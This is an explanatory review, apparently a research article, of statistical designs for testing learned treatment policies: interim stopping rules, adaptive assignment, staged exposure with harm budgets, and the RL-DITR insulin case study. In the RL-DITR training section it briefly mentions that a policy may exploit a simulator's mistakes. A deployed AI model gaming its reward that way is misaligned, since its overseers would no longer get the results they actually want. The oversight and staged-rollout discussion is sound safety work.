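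Another test of the method used data from a completed trial of behavioral and physical therapy for people with knee arthritis and mild depression, with a simulated interim analysis after 46 of 65 patients. The trial would have stopped early if its main outcome had been anxiety, but continued if it had been depression or pain. Investigators have to choose the main outcome before the first interim analysis, or they can stop the trial based on whichever outcome happens to cross the stopping boundary.

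Manschot and colleagues also use data from people who are partway through the trial. They fit a model to those who have finished, use it to predict the others' outcomes from their characteristics and progress so far, and correct the predictions with the weighted outcomes of those who have finished. The weights account for the random assignments and the chance of having finished by the interim analysis. As in the ADAPT-R analysis, a poor model only reduces precision in large samples, as long as enrollment is unrelated to people's outcomes.

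In one set of simulations with Pocock's rule and 80 percent power, trials enrolled an average of 729 people with this method and 1,017 with simple weighting of finishers. The false-positive rates were 4.9 and 7.2 percent, respectively. Most of the reduction in enrollment came from adjusting for participants' characteristics. Trials that made this adjustment using only finishers averaged 760 people, and a trial that made it with no interim look needed 758. Looking early and using partial data therefore reduced average enrollment by about 4 percent, but a trial could need as many as 869 people. With O'Brien and Fleming's rule, trials stopped early only 1.4 percent of the time, because only about 30 percent of the planned participants had finished by the interim look.

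Results were better in the simulated pain trial, which stopped after enrolling 146 of 284 people, 96 weeks ahead of schedule. Only the method that uses partial data crossed the O'Brien–Fleming threshold. This was a single simulated data set, so the result may not be typical. The method also assumes that nobody drops out. Manschot and colleagues advise choosing the sample size as if the analysis would use simple weights, then using the more efficient method at the interim analysis.

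When the outcome is survival, the amount of information depends on how many patients have died rather than how many have finished. *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes* (Wang, Cheng and Wahed, 2025) gives each patient a weight that changes over time. The weight reflects only the first random assignment until doctors know whether the patient has responded, and both assignments after that. Patients still in the first stage therefore contribute to the comparison of survival between regimes.

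In simulated trials of up to 500 people, with one interim look at the data after half of the expected events, O'Brien–Fleming thresholds reduced the average trial size to between 406 and 467 people with almost no loss of power. Pocock thresholds stopped trials sooner but reduced power by 3 to 8 percentage points, because the maximum size stayed at 500. The main test had a false-positive rate between 3.7 and 6.2 percent, but the rate reached 11 percent in some cases when bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the participants) supplied the estimate of the test's variability.

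### Looking at any time

Some investigators, such as a company that runs an AI agent on live cases, may want to check results every day, with no fixed number of looks or end date. They can use a confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. Investigators can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the interval they stop on is still valid.

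The price is width. An ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. For outcomes that are roughly normal with a known standard deviation, a common confidence sequence extends

√{(1 + k/n) × [ln(1 + n/k) + 2 ln(1/α)]}

standard errors, where n is the number of people so far, α is 0.05, and k is a constant that investigators choose beforehand. If k is about an eighth of the planned sample, the multiplier is 3.34 a fifth of the way through and 3.04 at the end. The final interval is 55 percent wider than an ordinary one, and making it equally narrow would take 2.4 times as many people.

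With a confidence sequence, the 349-person trial would have to plan for up to about 570 people to keep 80 percent power, compared with 429 for five looks under Pocock's rule. That is a large increase for looks that investigators may never take. A drug trial whose results are reviewed twice a year should use group-sequential thresholds. Confidence sequences make more sense when outcomes arrive quickly, are inexpensive to collect, and will be monitored constantly. They protect only against the errors caused by repeated looking, so investigators who switch outcomes or drop inconvenient cases will still get misleading results.

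### Why less evidence is enough to stop for harm

Declaring a policy beneficial can put it into use for thousands of people, so it requires strong evidence. Stopping for harm usually just returns people to the care they would otherwise have had. If the policy was not in fact harmful, developers lose time and patients may wait longer for a better policy, but continuing with a harmful policy injures the people in the trial.

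Suppose the 349-person trial has five looks and stops for harm whenever the new policy is at least 1.645 standard errors worse. This threshold is much looser than the first O'Brien–Fleming threshold for benefit, which is 4.56. If the policies are equal, the trial has about a 13 percent chance of stopping for apparent harm at some point. If the new policy has the benefit the trial was designed to detect, the chance is about 0.2 percent.

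The looser rule for harm doesn't make a false claim of benefit more likely, because a trial that stops for harm can't claim benefit. Investigators therefore don't need to raise the threshold for benefit to compensate. They can lower it only if the trial is certain to stop when it meets the harm rule. An independent monitoring committee usually decides whether to stop, and it may have good reasons to continue.

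For a specific injury, a simple count may be better than an average. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a severe episode of low blood sugar under usual care. If a new insulin policy were no worse, the chance of three or more such patients among the first 35 would be about 3 percent. Three cases would be a good reason to pause the trial and examine each one, though far too few to estimate the true rate.

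Wu and colleagues set stopping thresholds only for benefit, reasoning that SMARTs usually combine treatments that regulators have already approved individually for safety. That argument is weak for a learned policy. The AI Clinician sometimes recommended withholding vasopressors and most fluid from patients with low blood pressure, although both are standard treatments for sepsis. A trial of such a policy needs a rule for stopping early for harm, even if every drug in it is familiar.

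### Shifting assignment toward the better policy

Investigators can also keep the trial running and use response-adaptive assignment, updating the assignment probabilities as outcomes arrive so that later participants are more likely to get the option that has done best so far. One method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and assigns each option with a probability based on how likely it is to be the best.

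Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, adapted it for SMARTs. One version works like this:

1. Investigators assign people with equal probabilities until at least 25 have finished treatment in a way that fits each embedded regime. This is the burn-in period.
2. Each week, they estimate the value of every regime and the uncertainty of each estimate. They then draw many sets of plausible values. The share of draws in which regime j has the highest value is the current belief, bⱼ, that it is the best.
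3. They soften the beliefs with a damping constant c between 0 and 1, so that the probability of assigning regime j is rⱼ = bⱼᶜ / Σ bᶜ.
4. They raise any probability below 5 percent to 5 percent and rescale, so that every regime stays in use.

Suppose the beliefs for four regimes are 64, 25, 9 and 2 percent. With c = 1, investigators use them almost unchanged, except that the last regime gets about 5 percent. With c = 0.5, the probabilities are 46, 29, 17 and 8 percent. With c = 0, all four are 25 percent.

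In this version, investigators choose each person's whole regime at enrollment. In the sequential version, they assign one treatment at a time, using the latest results at each stage. They estimate the effects of the second-stage treatments first and work backward, as in Murphy's method for building a policy, so that the estimated effect of a first treatment includes how much it improves the later ones.

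Norwood and colleagues simulated a pain trial with 1,000 people and eight regimes. The table shows results for the sequential version, using the estimator they recommend.

| Assignment | People whose treatment fit the best regime | Trials that identified the best regime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 25.0 percent | 51.6 percent |
| Thompson sampling, c = 0.25 | 44.5 percent | 56.9 percent |
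| Thompson sampling, c = 0.5 | 49.1 percent | 54.8 percent |
| Thompson sampling, c = 1 | 53.8 percent | 51.9 percent |

Four of the eight regimes were nearly equal, and the other four were much worse. Mild adaptation assigned fewer participants to the poor regimes, which left more data for distinguishing between the good ones. Stronger adaptation helped more participants but tended to settle on one of the good regimes too soon.

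The gains for participants may be overstated. Enrollment took 24 weeks and each outcome took 12 weeks to observe, so about half of the participants must have enrolled before anyone's outcome was known. Even if everyone who enrolled later had received the best first treatment, the share of all participants who received it could not have exceeded 75 percent, but the paper reports up to 79 percent. The figures may leave out the burn-in period, in which case the average benefit across all participants would be smaller.

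Adaptation can also skew ordinary estimates in the final analysis. When a regime's early results are low by chance, few people are assigned to it afterward, so its average may stay too low, whereas chance high results lead to more assignments, which bring the average back toward the true value. Norwood and colleagues reweight participants to even out the variance as assignment probabilities change, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the best regime's true value in about 95 percent of trials. Estimates for that regime were more precise than under equal assignment, while estimates for the worst regime, which few people received, were more variable than the theory predicted.

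They didn't report the power to detect a difference between regimes. In a trial with only two groups, uneven assignment reduces power. If 80 percent of people get the better policy and 20 percent get the worse one, the trial needs about 545 people instead of 349 for the same power. About 109 of them would get the worse policy, compared with 175 under equal assignment. But this assumes that 80 percent get the better policy from the first day, which isn't possible in a real trial. A longer trial also delays the answer for everyone outside it.

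### Is adaptive assignment more ethical?

Supporters of favoring the policy that is doing better argue that investigators shouldn't keep assigning half of the participants to one that appears to be losing. Many opponents appeal to equipoise, the uncertainty about which treatment is better that justifies choosing at random. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review of the method, they argue that unequal assignment probabilities mean one treatment is already preferred, so assigning anyone to the other looks wrong. The review disputes two assumptions behind this argument, that the probabilities represent one person's beliefs about the treatments and that equipoise means an even balance of belief.

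*Rejoinder*, part of a published debate about adaptive and fixed designs, answers Begg, a critic who had called the practice "explicitly unethical." Experts are rarely split evenly, even when a trial begins. If 40 percent of experts favor a treatment, those experts may ethically give it to all their own patients, so it can't be wrong to give trial participants some chance of receiving it.

This argument is a good defense of unequal probabilities, but it doesn't show that they are better than equal ones, because if disagreement within the profession makes a 70 to 30 split acceptable, it makes an even split acceptable too. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* raises a related problem for supporters who believe that early results have already upset equipoise. Their design still assigns people to the treatment that appears worse, only less often. If the evidence is strong enough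 to create a duty to those people, assigning fewer people to that treatment doesn't fulfill the duty to those who still receive it.

The practical objections seem to me more serious than the argument about equipoise.

Early results often favor the worse policy. If one policy succeeds in 60 percent of cases and another in 50 percent, the worse one has about a one-in-five chance of being ahead after 25 people have tried each. Adaptation would then send more people to the worse policy. Norwood and colleagues acknowledge that a trial can get "stuck" in this way. A longer burn-in, more damping and a minimum probability for every option reduce this risk, but they also reduce the benefit to participants.

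Changes in success rates over time can also bias the comparison, as they can when a platform trial adds a treatment midway. Suppose two policies are equally good. In the first half of a trial, investigators assign 100 people to each, and 40 percent succeed. By the second half, nursing care has improved and 60 percent succeed, but the investigators have responded to chance results by assigning 160 people to the new policy and 40 to the old one. Pooling both halves gives a success rate of 52 percent for the new policy and 46 percent for the old, even though the policies did equally well in each half. Comparing people within each period removes this error, as does weighting each person by the inverse of the probability, at enrollment, of being assigned to the policy they received. In this example, weighting gives a success rate of 50 percent for both policies.

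Delayed outcomes limit how much a trial can adapt. *Adaptive Experiments Toward Learning Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Wei, Ma and Wang, 2023) follows the existing literature in assuming that outcomes arrive without delay and that their distribution doesn't shift. In the alcohol trial, with a year of recruitment and a year of follow-up, investigators would have assigned everyone before the first final outcome arrived. They could adapt to early signs such as drinking at two months, but a treatment that looks good then may not be the best first treatment in a regime.

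Adaptive assignment is therefore most useful when outcomes arrive quickly and investigators are comparing many regimes, particularly while they are still building a policy. For a confirmatory trial of one learned policy against usual care, fixed assignment probabilities with planned stopping rules are the better default. Fixed probabilities preserve power and keep the comparison simple, and the stopping rules let investigators stop assigning anyone to the worse policy if the evidence is strong enough.

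## How fast can exposure to a new policy be increased?

Stopping rules limit how long a trial keeps using a bad policy, but investigators also have to decide how much exposure the policy gets at first. Exposure means how many people the policy acts on, how consequential its actions may be, and how much it may do without a human's agreement. Investigators usually increase exposure in stages. Before each increase, the results must meet a condition fixed in advance, called a stage gate.

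Technology companies routinely increase exposure in stages. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) describes their phased releases as inspired by multi-phase clinical trials. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives the example of Apple's App Store, which can release an app update over seven days on a fixed schedule. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to what happened to the first users, which matters more for a policy that sets insulin doses, because a wrong dose does more harm than an app crash.

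### Four ways to increase exposure

| What increases | Example with an insulin policy | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| People | From 20 patients to 200 | More people are harmed, at the same rate |
| Autonomy | From advising a doctor to setting doses alone | Each patient's risk can rise, because nobody catches errors |
| Gravity of actions | From small adjustments to large overnight doses | Each error can do more damage |
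| Duration | From two days to six months | Each patient faces more decisions, and slow harms have time to appear |

A policy that seriously harms 1 percent of patients will harm about 2 in a group of 200 and about 20 in a group of 2,000, but each patient's risk is the same in both groups. Results from the small group apply to the large one if investigators drew both at random from the same population. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), who worked at Uber, warn in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* that a feature tested in a couple of cities may still cause trouble when every city gets it.

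Giving a policy more autonomy can change the risk to each person. In the experiment with a patient mannequin, physicians said they would stop 83 percent of unsafe recommendations. If that held on a real ward, removing the physicians would let about six times as many unsafe recommendations reach patients, with no change to the algorithm. A low rate of harm under supervision is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe without supervision. Investigators should also count the recommendations that supervisors stopped, because those are the errors that would get through at the next stage.

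It is best to increase one kind of exposure at a time so that any problem can be traced to the change that caused it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends release criteria that depend on an AI agent's autonomy, the range of things it can do and the sensitivity of the domain. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes limiting an updated agent's first release by users, tools, number of calls, data and time. Lonkar also points out that restoring the old version cannot reverse what the new one has already done outside the system. Permission to take irreversible actions should therefore come last.

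### Shadow testing and the steps after it

In shadow testing, investigators run a policy on live cases and record its choices without acting on them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, places this step after tests on stored cases and in simulation. Shadow testing shows whether the policy receives the right data in time and how often it recommends something dangerous. It exposes nobody to the policy's actions, so investigators can run it on thousands of cases.

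A trial in which the policy only makes recommendations can't show what would happen if it controlled treatment. Suppose an insulin policy recommends eight units at breakfast and the nurse gives five. The patient's blood sugar at noon then reflects five units, so the policy's noon recommendation is based on a level that its own breakfast dose would not have produced. As with past records, only some patients will receive the treatment the policy recommends at every step, and switching to the policy would have changed nothing for them.

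After shadow testing, a policy can first advise a human, then act with human approval for each action, and finally act alone. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar progression for AI agents, with each step based on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness.

The last step can be taken for some cases before others. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' ratings of a pilot sample to choose a rule for which answers an AI system may send without a human. It gives a statistical guarantee that the combined results meet the experts' standard, even though the best-looking rule was chosen on the same data. *READY or Not* (2026) instead accounts for selection by freezing the cheapest oversight policy that meets set risk limits and testing it on held-out cases. Either result can become out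 of date if live cases come to differ from the pilot cases or human reviewers grow less attentive.

### What early drug trials do

The first trials of a new cancer drug have a similar problem. Doctors want to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, but they don't know in advance where it lies. The traditional approach is the 3+3 rule:

1. Doctors give three patients the lowest dose and wait, usually a few weeks, for serious side effects.
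2. If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose.
3. If one of the three does, three more patients get the same dose. Doctors go higher only if none of these three has a serious side effect.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, doctors stop and usually select the dose below.

If a dose causes serious side effects in a share p of patients, the chance that doctors go on to the next dose is

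(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The rule allows escalation to the next dose 91 percent of the time when each patient has a 10 percent chance of a dose-limiting toxicity, 49 percent when that chance is 30 percent, and 17 percent when it is 50 percent. The rule is simple enough to run without a statistician, but it often allows escalation beyond a dose that is already fairly toxic.

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, uses the results from all doses instead of only the current one. Doctors start by guessing the chance of toxicity at each dose, such as 5, 12, 25 and 40 percent. One common model raises each guess to the same power, which starts at 1 and is updated as results arrive. If early patients do worse than expected, the power might fall to 0.7, and the estimates would become 12, 23, 38 and 53 percent. With a target of 25 percent, the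 next patient would get the second dose instead of the third. A later variant, escalation with overdose control, also limits the chance of giving a patient too high a dose.

Investigators testing a policy can follow dose-escalation trials in waiting for a small group's results before exposing the next group. The analogy is otherwise weaker, because exposure to a policy has no single scale comparable to dose. Toxicity normally rises with the dose, so results at one dose help predict results at other doses. Adding people to a policy trial doesn't make the policy stronger for anyone, and results under supervision don't reliably predict results without it. In the study of complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw an algorithm's recommendation scored much better than the algorithm would have scored alone.

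Patients mostly react to a drug individually, but a single software fault can give every patient in the same situation the wrong dose on the same morning. Developers may also retrain a policy between trial stages, whereas a drug remains the same molecule throughout.

The acceptable level of harm also differs. Cancer patients with few other options may accept a 25 percent chance of a serious side effect, but an insulin policy must be far safer. By the rule of three, a group of three or six people is too small to demonstrate that level of safety.

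### Setting a budget for harm

Li, Mao and Bojinov designed their method for companies that test new features, but the idea also applies to policies. Investigators decide how much total harm they are willing to risk, and the method calculates how many people they may expose at each stage.

The cost of the trial up to stage t is

Rₜ = Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

where the sum covers everyone who has received the new policy so far, Yᵢ(1) is person i's outcome under it, and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome that person would have had under the current policy. A negative R means that the new policy has done harm overall. Investigators estimate the unobserved outcomes, Yᵢ(0), from a randomized control group.

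They then choose a budget B, which is a negative number, and a tolerance δ. The design has to satisfy

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the total at the end. Li and colleagues call spending the whole budget "ruin", and δ is the largest acceptable chance of it. Each stage gets its own share of the tolerance, Δₜ, and the shares must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

With five equal stages and δ = 5 percent, each Δₜ is 1.02 percent. At each stage, investigators expose the largest number of people, m, that keeps the chance of having used up the budget by the end of that stage at or below Δₜ. The method never assigns more than half of a stage's participants to the new policy.

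If outcomes are roughly normal, the condition on m is

[B − S − μ(m)] / σ(m) ≤ Φ⁻¹(Δₜ)

S is the sum of the outcomes already observed under the new policy. μ(m) and σ(m) are the mean and standard deviation of the model's prediction for the sum of the next group's outcomes, minus what everyone exposed so far would have had under the current policy. Φ⁻¹(Δₜ) is the point on a standard normal curve with probability Δₜ below it, which is −2.32 when Δₜ is 1.02 percent.

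### A worked ramp

Suppose B = −100, δ = 5 percent, and there are five equal stages. Before the trial, investigators expect an average outcome of 0 under both policies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for their uncertainty about each average. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 10. For the first group, μ is 0 and

σ² = m²(0.5² + 0.5²) + m(10² + 10²) = 0.5m² + 200m

The first term grows with the square of m because an error about the average affects everyone in the group. The condition requires σ to be at most 100 / 2.32, or about 43. σ is 42.9 for nine people and 45.3 for ten, so the first group has nine people.

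The table shows how the first group's average outcome affects the size of the second group, if nine control participants average 0.

| First group's average | Estimated total gain or loss | Budget remaining | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +45 | 145 | 14 people |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 4 people |
| −5 | −45 | 55 | 0 people |

The second group is smaller than the first even after a neutral result, because investigators still don't know how the first nine people would have done under the current policy. That uncertainty counts against the budget along with the risk to new people. After a bad result, the uncertainty alone uses up the whole budget, so exposure stops.

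Chance can easily stop exposure to a harmless policy. In this example, exposure stops if the first nine people average below about −2.5. A policy with no effect has roughly a 23 percent chance of that, because the average of nine outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a standard deviation of 3.3. A larger budget allows a more than proportionately larger first group, because the random variation in a group's total grows more slowly than the group does. With B = −1,000, the first group could have 441 people.

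Li and colleagues tested the method in simulated trials with ten stages of 500 people, a budget of −500 and a tolerance of 5 percent. Only about 1.2 percent of the trials used up the budget, whether outcomes were normal, correlated, binary or moderately prone to extremes. The rate exceeded the tolerance when the new policy got steadily worse from one stage to the next, because the method sizes each group using results from earlier stages. Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from summary statistics. The actual schedule roughly matched one that the method would produce if it held back most of the budget for later stages. Neither the simulations nor the reconstruction tested the method on a live release.

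The method can fail when a policy's effect worsens, which may well happen when the policy gains autonomy or starts to take more serious actions. Investigators can use the method to add people while the level of autonomy stays the same. When they raise the level, they should treat the policy as a new one, with fresh uncertainty about its effect and a small first group.

The method also lets gains for some people offset losses to others. In the worked example, after a good first result, later participants may lose a total of 145 points instead of 100. A company measuring revenue has no reason to object, but a patient in the second group doesn't benefit from the first group's good luck. Medical investigators could refuse to add gains back to the budget, though exposure would then increase more slowly.

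Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, address the related question of how often to replace a policy that developers keep retraining. They limit the expected number of updates that make the policy worse. They find that a much stricter limit requires only moderately longer waits between updates, because the wait grows with the logarithm of the strictness. Their method doesn't limit how much worse an update can make the policy, since it counts a 0.1-point drop in performance the same as a 10-point drop.

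### Requiring evidence before each increase

A budget allows some exposure before there is any evidence that the new policy is good. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed in 2015, has a stricter gate. The user sets a minimum acceptable value and a tolerance δ, and the method returns a policy worse than that minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the value of the current policy, the gate is

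lower confidence bound on V(new policy) > V(current policy)

In the worked ramp, nine people averaging +5 against nine controls averaging 0 would not pass. The standard error of the difference is 4.7, so the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is about −2.8. The same difference would pass with about 22 people in each group. But the budget rule would already allow 14 more people onto the new policy.

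The current policy's value is often uncertain too, so *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) requires the lower bound for the new policy to exceed an upper bound for the current one. Each bound can be wrong with probability up to δ, so the total error rate can reach 2δ. Putting a single bound on the difference avoids this. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such a bound to choose how many answers a language model should draft before a scoring system picks one. It keeps the current setting unless the lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

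Thomas and colleagues meant their gate to work on past data, before anyone is exposed. This is rarely feasible for long sequences. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains that importance weighting produces a few enormous values, which make reliable bounds hard to calculate. In the coin-flip clinic, for example, each matching patient has a weight of 1,024. If survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, would subtract 12.5 from an estimate based on 10,000 patients, making the bound worthless. It would subtract only 0.04 from an estimate based on 1,000 people who had actually followed the policy. Analysts can get tighter bounds from past data by assuming that averages are roughly normal, but *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls such methods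 only "semi-safe", because the assumption may be false.

The chance of passing a bad policy also grows when developers use the gate repeatedly. The 2015 paper put the chance of passing at least one at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k uses. Five uses at δ = 5 percent could therefore have up to a 25 percent chance of passing at least one bad policy, and keeping the total at 5 percent would mean testing each at 1 percent.

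Strict gates also reject some good policies. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) models a program in which a treatment must pass significance tests in a pilot and a follow-up trial before anyone adopts it. If each test has 80 percent power, a treatment that works passes both only 64 percent of the time, and it would pass five such tests only 33 percent of the time.

Some companies use a much weaker gate and expand unless they detect harm. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a feature goes from 1 percent of users to 5, 20, 50 and then 100 percent over five days. The system monitors crashes and failed logins using a test that remains valid when results are checked continuously. This approach works for faults that show up within hours in thousands of sessions. It is dangerous in a small trial, which will rarely have enough data to detect harm.

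Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, criticize the version of this rule that accepts a product change if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. As with dropping reviews of an AI agent's actions, having less data makes approval easier. An estimated effect of −2 would pass with a standard error of 4 but not with a standard error of 1. They propose using the expected loss instead, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its average size if it occurs:

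expected loss = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

where d is the estimated effect, s its standard error, and φ and Φ the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal curve. The expected loss is 2.8 in the noisy trial and 2.0 in the precise one, so the noisy trial is now harder to approve. A threshold on this measure reproduced all 17 past decisions by an expert committee at Meta. When they predicted each decision from the others, it still matched all 14 approvals but only two of the three rejections. That is a small sample, and the committee may not have been right.

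A gate can also have more than two outcomes. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends an AI agent to manual review when a test is inconclusive, instead of approving or blocking it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets a policy abstain on individual cases where several near-best policies disagree. Developers can then use the policy where the evidence is clear and keep the current treatment elsewhere. The method covers one treatment decision per person, not a sequence.

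A budget suits the start of a trial, when there is too little evidence to pass a strict test, because it limits the damage while investigators collect more. Before giving everyone the new policy, investigators should require a lower bound on its value that is above the current policy's value, or above a noninferiority margin if matching current care is enough.

### Where these methods can fail

The budget rule uses each group's results to set the size of the next. If outcomes take three months and a new group starts every week, all five groups will have started before the first result arrives. Investigators can correct for this by counting people with pending outcomes against the budget. In the worked ramp, the first nine people would then use the full allowance, and nobody else could start until results came in.

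Li and colleagues assume there is no interference between people, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose a sepsis policy asks for an extra nurse visit every hour. The nurses on a 40-patient ward can cope when two patients are on the policy, but when 20 are, they are late to everyone, including the controls. The trial may then find no difference between the groups even though both are doing worse. To detect this, investigators have to randomize whole wards to different levels of exposure, which takes more participants.

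In the worked ramp, the investigators' priors carry as much weight as data from 400 people on each policy, so wrong priors are slow to correct. After nine people average −5, the estimated average under the new policy falls only to −0.11. Group sizes then change almost entirely because the budget has shrunk, since the estimate has barely moved. If the new policy actually lowers outcomes by 5 points per person on average, the chance that the first nine people use up the whole budget is about 10 percent, not 1 percent. Investigators who know little should start with wider uncertainty. A standard deviation of 5 for each average, instead of 0.5, would reduce the first group from nine people to four.

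Li and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't assume normally distributed outcomes and accepts other definitions of cost, such as the worst result across several measures. Its bound is much looser, so with the numbers above, nobody could enter the first group unless the budget were larger. A group of nine would need a budget of about −423.

*Rare catastrophes.* Suppose almost everyone gains one point under a policy, but one person in 2,000 loses a thousand. There is a 78 percent chance that the first 500 people include no such loss. In that case, the budget would grow from 100 to about 600, and the method would recommend rapid expansion, even though a single catastrophe would exhaust the budget. The lower-bound gate could fail in the same way. Even with perfect information, it would approve the policy, because the average effect is positive, at about half a point.

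Adjusting an average can't fix this, so investigators need separate limits that good average results can't relax, such as a maximum dose built into the pump, a pause after any single severe injury, and a cap on how many people can be exposed before someone reviews the first serious cases. Lonkar's proposal for AI agents has a similar rule that a high task score cannot make up for breaking a mandatory constraint, but Lonkar has not tested it on a real agent.

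## How have learned policies moved from simulation to real use?

RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system built in Shanghai, is a well-documented example of a learned policy that developers moved in stages from old records to patients. It recommends doses for people with type 2 diabetes who are in hospital to control their blood sugar. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe five steps: training, a comparison with physicians on past cases, a review of cases from another hospital, bedside use and a small trial.

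### Training RL-DITR on simulated patients

The developers started with the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, then trained two models. The patient model predicts how someone's blood sugar will respond to a dose, so it can serve as a simulator. The policy model recommends doses. It learned partly by reinforcement learning, trying doses on simulated patients and adjusting to earn a higher reward. The reward is highest when blood sugar is near a healthy level and −1 for any reading below 70 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

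A policy trained only in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The developers therefore also penalized the policy for straying from the doses that doctors had given. The penalty keeps the policy's recommendations close to actions in the data but limits how much it can improve on the doctors.

The simulator was fairly crude. Its predictions for test patients were off by an average of 2.1 to 2.3 millimoles per liter (mmol/L), while the target range, from 3.9 to 10.0, spans only 6.1. An error of that size could make a dangerously low reading of 3.4 look like a safe 5.5.

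On past cases, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units. This suggests that it had learned to imitate doctors, which is useful for safety but doesn't show whether it would do better than they did. Wang and colleagues also found that blood sugar was best controlled in patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. That is weak evidence, because the same pattern appeared in the sepsis data even for random doses.

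### Comparing its doses with physicians' doses

In the second step, RL-DITR and 15 physicians recommended doses for 40 past patients. Three specialists, who didn't know where each plan came from, set a reference dose for each of 226 injections.

| Source of the doses | Average distance from the specialists' dose |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians (1–3 years of experience) | 1.46 units |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
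| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Senior physicians (8–20 years) | 0.95 units |

The result suggests that specialists would find most of the doses reasonable. But the measure favors whoever prescribes most like the specialists, who worked at Zhongshan Hospital. RL-DITR had been trained to imitate doctors at the same hospital, which was one of the two that supplied the training records.

The third step dealt with that problem by using 45 patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. For 40 randomly chosen cases, specialists compared RL-DITR's plan with the one the patient had received, again without knowing which was which. They preferred RL-DITR's plan 64.2 percent of the time, and 65.8 percent when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

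Three specialists judged only 40 cases, so 64.2 percent is about 77 of 120 judgments. If the specialists nearly always agreed, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 49 to 79 percent, which includes an even split. The specialists were consistent on repeat review, but they could have been consistently wrong. As in shadow testing, neither comparison could show what would happen to a patient who followed RL-DITR for several days.

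### RL-DITR at the bedside

Zhongshan Hospital connected RL-DITR to its live records in November 2021. In May 2022, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 consecutive plans for 20 patients and used the ones they approved. They judged about 70 percent of the plans acceptable. After working with the system for at least two more weeks, they repeated the review and were willing to adopt 77.5 percent, well above the initial adoption rate.

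This step showed that the software could read patients' data and produce a usable plan in time, which no test on stored cases can show. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher adoption rate as growing trust. The physicians' opinions had changed but the algorithm had not, so the higher rate is not evidence that the doses had improved. Forty plans are also too few to rule out dangerous ones. Even if all 40 had been safe, the result would have been compatible with up to 7 percent of plans being dangerous.

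In the final step, 16 patients received doses based on RL-DITR's recommendations for up to five days between June and October 2022. Average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent, while time below the range stayed at about 1 percent. No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with only 16 patients, the true rate could have been as high as 17 percent.

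The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to RL-DITR. The patients had been admitted for poor control, ate standard hospital meals and had their insulin adjusted every day, so most would probably have improved under any competent doctor. When the investigators chose the sample size, they assumed that average blood sugar would fall by 2.5 mmol/L when clinicians optimize insulin, and with RL-DITR it fell by exactly that amount.

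Physicians adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of confidence in the algorithm, and rejected about one in ten. Physicians confirmed doses twice a day, or up to ten times per patient. If each decision had an independent 90.2 percent chance of adoption, about 36 percent of patients with ten decisions would have followed the algorithm throughout. The trial therefore tested RL-DITR together with physicians who corrected it. If the rejected doses were the most dangerous ones, the algorithm would do worse on its own.

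Wang and colleagues call for a large randomized trial at several hospitals. The same group published a randomized trial of an AI insulin system in 2025, but that trial tested a different algorithm.

### The randomized trial of iNCDSS

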